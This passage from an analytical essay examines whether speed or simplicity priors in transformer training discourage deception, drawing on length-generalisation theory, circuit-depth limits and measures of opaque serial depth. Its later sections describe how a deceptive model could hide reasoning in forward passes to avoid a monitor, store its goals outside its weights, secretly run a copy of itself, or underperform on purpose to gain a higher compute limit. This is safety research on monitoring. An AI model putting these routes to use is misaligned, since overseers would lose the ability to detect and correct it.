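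The conjecture is still difficult to refute because it also requires training data varied enough to rule out every shorter program that would fail on longer inputs. When the researchers included many more long carries in training, networks did generalise on addition in the usual order. If a network fails, the data may not have been varied enough, and nobody has a practical way to check by finding the shortest program that fits them. Zhou and colleagues accept that they can't say in advance how much variety is enough. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting parameters mixes many computations together.

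### A check that training does not remove

One experiment by Zhou and colleagues separates program length from circuit size. A transformer receives 20 bits and must output whether all of them are 1. In training, half the examples contain only 1s, and the others have a single 0 among the first 15 bits. In the test, the 0 appears among the last five.

A circuit that checks the first 15 bits needs 14 AND gates, while one that checks all 20 needs 19. Both fit the training data. The smallest circuit therefore ignores the last five bits and misclassifies every test input that contains a 0. In RASP-L, searching for a 0 anywhere takes one line, and limiting the search to the first 15 positions would make the program longer. The trained transformer got every test input right.

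The deletion argument's prediction fails in this small case. The transformer kept five checks that never made a difference in training, because it applies the same parameters at every position, so five more checks take no extra parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that simple fully connected networks, which don't reuse parameters, don't behave this way.

### Proofs about counting programs

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a related language, *C-RASP*, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. C-RASP programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. In the paper's version, programs can also look back a fixed number of positions and use patterns that repeat at regular intervals.

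For example, a C-RASP program can test whether a string contains "ab" by marking each "b" that comes directly after an "a", counting the marks, and accepting if there is at least one. But no C-RASP program can determine, in a string of a's, b's and e's, whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b". The program can't tell from total counts which letter came last, and looking back a fixed distance fails if the string ends in enough e's. Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of these operations works either. A machine with two states can do the task by remembering the last letter that wasn't an "e".

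They also prove a guarantee for an idealised learner that, at each stage n, finds a transformer with nearly the lowest cost among those correct on all inputs up to length n/2. The cost adds up the numbers of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, several measures of parameter size, and a penalty on attention that depends on distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then from some stage on the learner's transformers are also correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because the cost limit leaves only finitely many algorithms, and every wrong one eventually fails on a training input and is ruled out.

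The kind of transformer in the guarantee can't copy arbitrary strings. Huang and colleagues show that when an input has two halves of N symbols each, the second half can receive only about C × log N bits from the first, where C doesn't depend on N. Copying N random bits requires receiving all N, so any fixed C is too small for long enough strings. A transformer can still copy strings up to any chosen length, but its complexity has to grow with that length.

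Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages defined by simple machines. Thirteen of the languages had C-RASP programs, and the researchers proved that the other four had none. The networks generalised to the longer inputs on all the languages except those four. Standard measures from circuit complexity predicted the results much less well. Most of the outcomes weren't new, because earlier studies had already tested many of these tasks, but the proofs settled the classification without relying on how networks behaved.

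The networks in these experiments were trained in the ordinary way, which doesn't explicitly minimise the objective in the theorem. The results therefore support the classification more directly than the mechanism. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) gives a reason the two might be linked. For tasks outside C-RASP, a transformer needs more or larger parameters to handle longer inputs, so a learner that favours simple solutions will probably settle on one that works only for the training lengths.

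Work in 2026 has made the prediction easier to test in advance. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given language of the simple-machine type has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, networks generalised reliably on languages with such a program, while accuracy on the others fell rapidly beyond the training length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for this kind of transformer and uses an extension that also covers training on a growing vocabulary.

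The guarantee gives little practical guidance on how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) considers C-RASP the most predictive framework available, but reports that no algorithm can compute the required length in general. For a restricted version of C-RASP, the length can be exponential in the size of the program. Real transformers often generalise after training on much shorter inputs, which the theorem doesn't explain.

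Changing the architecture changes which tasks are easy, as predicted. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. These networks generalised better than standard transformers on tasks such as parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols, which a short RASP-L program can solve only if it can repeat its steps.

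### Shallow shortcuts

A standard transformer can't carry out one consecutive step per symbol on a long input, because the input may have thousands of symbols and the transformer only six layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies what transformers do instead when simulating *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states that change state after each symbol. A *shortcut* gives the same sequence of states with far fewer layers than symbols.

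Suppose a corridor has three places, and each symbol means "move left if possible" or "move right if possible". The obvious method follows the moves one by one. A shortcut first works out where each pair of moves leads from every starting place. For example, "left, then right" takes someone from places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 2 and 3, respectively. The network can do this for all the pairs at once, then combine pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on, so a thousand moves take ten rounds instead of a thousand steps.

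Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has such a shortcut, whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length. For many automata, constant depth is enough, and a corridor of any length needs only two layers. But a shallower solution can be much wider. In their general constant-depth construction, the upper bound on width grows extremely fast with the number of states, so a penalty on depth and a penalty on circuit size can favour different solutions.

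In experiments, networks given ordinary training learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata. This supports the prediction that networks learn shallow solutions, but it is only weak evidence that training favors them over step-by-step ones. A network with far fewer layers than input symbols can't process the symbols one per layer, so its architecture rules out the step-by-step solution before training begins.

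The shortcuts did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input, including longer ones, and recurrent networks did better when the training data gave less information about the intermediate states. Parity shows how a shortcut can fail on unfamiliar input. One transformer layer can add up all the bits at once and then decide whether the total is odd, but it has to learn which totals are odd. Training on 50-bit strings includes no totals above 50. Even at length 50, only about one random string in 42,000 has at most 10 ones or at least 40, so mistakes on those strings would barely affect the network's training score.

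A recurrent solution that flips a single stored bit has no such limit. Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn step-by-step solutions by having them write out each state and attend more to recent positions. Without this help, the network learned a solution that used fewer steps and fitted the training data but failed on other data, much as Hubinger feared in discussing bouncing spheres.

### Does double descent count against speed priors?

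Hubinger also uses *double descent* as evidence. As researchers make a network larger, its errors on new data often fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit the training data perfectly, then fall again. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger treats a network's size as a measure of how much computation it needs, so a speed prior would choose the smallest network that fits the data, which is the worst size for generalisation.

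A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width, which adds gates but no consecutive steps. Double descent in width therefore provides little evidence about penalties on depth or serial time, though it is still relevant to penalties on total computation.

In reply to his own argument, Hubinger similarly notes that networks with very different width-to-depth ratios can perform equally well, so a strong penalty on depth seems compatible with good performance. This shows that shallow networks needn't be worse, but it isn't evidence that choosing the shallowest one improves generalisation.

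Even for total computation, the argument works only if a larger network has learned a function that needs more gates, which need not be true. Many of its neurons may contribute nothing, and in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, surplus neurons don't prevent finding the function of a much smaller "teacher" network. Double descent is good evidence against choosing the smallest *network* that fits the data, but the error curves don't show whether the best *function* has a small circuit.

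### Which measures predicted best

| Measure of cost | Largest tests described here | Prediction before the result? | Match with trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of weight norm | 12,769 possible inputs | Yes | Good, including a return to memorising |
| Margin | Sums of two to four numbers with a small modulus | Mostly no | Near exact in special networks, partial in ordinary ones |
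| RASP-L program length | Inputs of up to 150 symbols | For the altered tasks | Good, but the conjecture is hard to refute |
| Existence of a C-RASP program | Inputs of up to 150 symbols | Classified by proof, though many results were known | Very good |
| Depth | Simple automata | The architecture forced the result | Correct, but with poor generalisation |

Complexity measures tailored to a particular architecture or training method predicted best. Weight norm worked where training included weight decay, and programs built from a transformer's own operations worked for transformers. Ordinary code length predicted far too low a threshold for modular addition, and circuit size predicted the wrong result in the 20-bit experiment. None of the successful predictions needed a separate penalty for running time.

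The tasks were small because this kind of test requires knowing the most efficient solution, or at least proving that one exists. Most of the networks were small too, and the modular-addition transformers that ungrokked had a single layer. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in larger systems, but they point out that language modelling needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. No single circuit fits the training data alone, so it is less clear how to measure a circuit's efficiency or compare it with an alternative.

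## Computation time in fixed-depth and reasoning models

Ordinary training doesn't penalise running time, so gradient descent gets no signal that favours programs that finish early. A standard network with 60 layers runs all 60 on every input. If it computes the answer by layer 20, the other 40 layers still run, and the training loss is the same as if the answer had required all 60.

A fixed-depth network's number of layers acts as a time limit. The network can't run a program that needs more consecutive steps than its layers provide, but every program within the limit takes the same time. Epiplexity treats time the same way.

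Programs inside a network also share its limited capacity. Neurons used to compute whether it is safe to defect can't help with the task at the same time. This matters only if the task would have benefited from those neurons. When a task leaves much of the network idle, extra reasoning uses up nothing except the weights it needs.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that developers' budgets are another source of pressure to limit computation time. If developers run a network twice as many times per episode, they can train it on only half as many episodes with the same budget. According to the post, this pressure should last because new chips do more work in parallel but hardly speed up consecutive steps. However, the pressure affects where developers set the limit, not which program training selects within it.

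### What a fixed depth rules out

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. They compared transformers with *threshold circuits*, whose gates can take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, reads n tokens (words or pieces of words), and stores each number with at most a constant times log n bits of precision, then a threshold circuit of constant depth, with a number of gates polynomial in n, computes the same function. The class of problems that such circuits solve is called TC⁰.

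The limit comes from the transformer's parallelism. Each layer mostly multiplies numbers and adds many of them at once, which a threshold circuit can do in constant depth. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore compute a fixed number of layers, however long the input.

The limit depends on the assumed precision. Logarithmic precision lets a transformer keep track of positions in its input, since twenty bits are enough to number a million tokens. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, constant precision lowers the limit to constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1. Unlimited precision can make transformers much more powerful, but researchers widely regard it as unrealistic.

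Horn-clause satisfiability, a form of logical deduction, probably lies outside TC⁰. The input lists facts and rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", and the task is to decide whether they lead to a contradiction. A program can apply the rules one after another, but a chain of 1,000 rules may take 1,000 rounds. This task is as hard as any that a program can solve in polynomial time, so a constant-depth solution would mean that TC⁰ contains all such tasks. Theorists doubt that it does, though Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open.

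The theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length and doesn't determine the length at which a given network fails. A 60-layer network might follow every chain of deductions in a short text. Shallow networks can also compress many consecutive steps into a few layers, as in the automaton shortcuts described earlier.

### What written reasoning adds

A model can get past this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each forward pass adds a token to the text, and the next pass reads everything written so far, so each token gives the model another run through all its layers. In the deduction task, the model can write down each new fact and use it in the next step. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*.

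Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The machine can overwrite the symbols on its tape, while the transformer can only add to its text. Each token therefore records what the machine did at that step, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer looks back over the text:

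1. It adds up all the movements to get the current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol written at that step.

How much this helps depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and probably still not the deduction task |
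| About n | Any finite automaton |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The simulation uses an idealised form of attention and slightly modified rescaling of numbers between layers. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

Even a small increase in the number of tokens makes more problems solvable. For example, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers that write about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that transformers limited to about n tokens can't. If n and n^1.01 tokens were equally powerful, padding the inputs with blank symbols would show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 were too. Repeating this argument would eventually make n and n⁹ equally powerful, which earlier results had ruled out.

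A cap on written reasoning therefore excludes some programs, just as a time limit does on an ordinary computer. The theorem doesn't show whether deceptive programs are among them.

### Opaque serial depth

How much consecutive reasoning can a model do without writing anything down? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure this. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. The method is as follows:

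1. Treat the model's whole run, including every forward pass, as one large circuit whose gates perform simple operations on one or two numbers.
2. Mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens in the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
3. Find the longest path that runs from one marked point to another without passing through a third.

Computation time here means the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes a given function. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds.

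For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length would add only 20.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to newer models, including DiffusionGemma, which revises a whole block of text up to 48 times instead of writing its tokens in order. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that people can't read directly.

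| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | By hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | By hand |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | Automatic |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between rounds are readable | 23,571 | Automatic |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | Automatic |

The automatic calculator gives figures for Gemma 3 that are about 28 per cent higher than hand calculations, so small differences between automatic and hand-calculated figures mean little.

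The two figures for DiffusionGemma differ by a factor of 26, depending on whether the states between rounds count as readable. To test whether they are readable, Engels and colleagues restricted the lists of numbers to information about tokens with a probability above 3 per cent, and the model did as well on benchmarks as before. Most of these tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, which supports the lower figure. A model trained differently might use the same channel to carry information that is much harder to read.

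Results are inconsistent for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for a conventional model with a similar number of active parameters, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, is well above that for the conventional Gemma 4 31B.

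Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to make the judgement about readability possible before training. They count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from material that people understand, if developers added no new symbols or vectors without such a meaning, and if they didn't retrain the model to use the tokens as a code for other data. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and a text of S tokens, their measure is roughly

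L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Their gates can do more in one step than those in the original definition, so Gemma 3 1B gets 1,954 instead of 4,490. Figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

By this measure, no open-source reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double only every three or four years. A new architecture could increase depth much faster. If a model fed its internal state back into its first layer 1,000 times instead of writing tokens, its depth would be 1,000 times that of one forward pass.

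High depth doesn't prove that a model does reasoning that it doesn't write down. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, gets 12,200 steps of its depth from a repeated rescaling that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so no planning could happen in those steps. Low depth is more informative because it limits how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be.

### Where training can charge for time

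To charge for time, developers have to let the amount of computation vary and then penalise it. One way is *learned halting*. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, and after each round it gives a probability of stopping. Let p(n) be the resulting probability that it stops after exactly n rounds, and let E(n) be its error if it does. Training can then minimise

the sum over n of p(n) × (E(n) + τn)

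The term τn is a *ponder cost*, a penalty of τ for each round. The probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters, so gradient descent can adjust them even though the number of rounds is a whole number.

Suppose the penalty per round, τ, is 0.01, and a network could stop after three rounds or continue to eight. The five extra rounds add 0.05 to the total penalty, so they are worthwhile if they reduce the error from 0.30 to 0.20, but not if they reduce it only to 0.27. This penalty grows linearly with time, so it is much harsher on long computations than the time penalty in Kt, which grows logarithmically.

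A *looped transformer* that always runs its layers eight times does the same amount of computation on every input, just as a standard network does, so repeating layers doesn't by itself create a penalty on computation time. Its opaque serial depth is eight times that of a single run. In some proposed designs, the early rounds for one token can also read internal results from the late rounds for previous tokens, so depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

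This may already matter in practice. Sheffield and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a chain of thought that is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors' were. Some press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It is unclear why the chain of thought became harder to monitor.

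A model can also save time without a training penalty on computation time. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 of its 48 possible rounds because a fixed rule stops it once the model's predictions are confident and no longer changing. The rule doesn't compare the benefit of another round with the computation it would take.

Reasoning models offer a more direct way to charge for time, because the length of their chain of thought already varies. Developers train them by *reinforcement learning*: the model writes some reasoning and an answer, and training makes text that earned a high reward more likely. A *length penalty* subtracts a small amount per token:

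reward = score for the answer − λ × number of tokens

If a correct answer scores 1 and the penalty per token, λ, is 0.00001, then 10,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.1. They are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

Because this penalty counts tokens, a model can reduce it without reasoning less by doing several steps of reasoning in one forward pass. Developers can also deliberately train it to do this. The model's opaque serial depth stays the same, but the model uses more of it. The remaining text may also become too terse to follow. Sheffield and colleagues still count such text as readable, because their measure excludes the effects of ordinary training after the model has learned its language. A model trained with a strong length penalty could therefore have a low measured depth and a chain of thought that nobody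 understands.

### Where deception would take time

The argument that deception costs time assumes that training penalises the extra time. Whether it does depends on where the deceptive reasoning takes place.

A model incurs no penalty for computation time within a forward pass. Competition for capacity might still discourage deceptive reasoning, as in Carlsmith's estimate, but only if the task needs that capacity.

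The depth limit has more effect on long plans. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many dangerous projects, such as secretly running a copy of a model inside its developer's company, require many consecutive planning steps. A model with low opaque serial depth would have to write some of that planning down, where a monitor could find it. This makes such plans easier to catch, but it doesn't make training less likely to produce a model that would form them.

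In written reasoning, deception does incur a length penalty. If the penalty λ is 0.00001 per token, 50 tokens about whether to cooperate reduce the reward by 0.0005. This small reduction recurs in every episode, and training could gradually remove the tokens if they don't improve the answer.

A length penalty may shorten a model's written reasoning about whether to cooperate without removing the motive behind it. The model might stop this reasoning, or it might do the same reasoning within its forward passes, where no penalty applies. Both changes shorten the text by the same amount. Moving the reasoning into forward passes is easier for a model with more opaque serial depth, so combining a length penalty with a looped architecture could hide deceptive reasoning without reducing it.

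None of the works in this section tests whether a penalty on computation makes models more honest. The studies of opaque serial depth measure how much a model could do unseen. Engels and colleagues also measured how well a monitor could answer questions about DiffusionGemma from its text. They found the model about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, but they didn't vary a penalty on computation. A convincing test would have to compare models trained with different penalties and detect deception from what the models do, because the penalty itself changes what they write.

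A model with memory that lasts between episodes can store its conclusion and avoid most of the time needed to work it out again, as explained earlier. It can reread a written note or a stored list of internal numbers about equally quickly, but developers can read only the note, so the kind of memory matters a lot for oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model can repeatedly read such a list, process its contents and write back the result, its layers, width and text length don't bound its opaque serial depth.

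A time penalty could encourage the use of memory. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that a deceptive program expecting training to erase its goal would try to store information outside its parameters for its later self.

### Raising the limit only when performance requires it

The same post's proposal to increase thinking time gradually, mentioned earlier, needs no ponder cost. The developers use a network that can run several rounds before each action, and control the number of rounds themselves:

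1. Start with a small number of rounds and train the network.
2. If it performs well enough, stop.
3. If it doesn't, allow slightly more rounds and continue training.

Suppose the honest program needs 20 rounds and the rederiving deceiver needs 23 because of its extra reasoning. If developers raise the limit one round at a time, they reach 20 first and stop.

Each increase in the limit has to be smaller than the difference in the number of rounds the two programs need. If developers raised the limit from 16 rounds to 24, both programs would become possible together, and a preference for short programs might select the deceptive one. A round is a complete run of the network, so if the deceptive reasoning fits into spare capacity in a single round, no limit on rounds can allow one program and exclude the other.

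The procedure also relies on training to find the honest program once it fits. The experiments on parity showed that gradient descent can miss a program the network is able to run. If that happened at 20 rounds, the developers would see poor performance and raise the limit to 23. A program that was already deceptive could get the same increase by deliberately performing badly.

Even if training finds the honest program at 20 rounds, the limit constrains the network only on the hardest tasks. On a task that needs five rounds, further training could fill the other 15 with other reasoning without penalty. A ponder cost would penalize those rounds because it applies to the time used on each input. Developers could combine the two methods, but they would have to choose τ, which brings back the problem of finding the right exchange rate.
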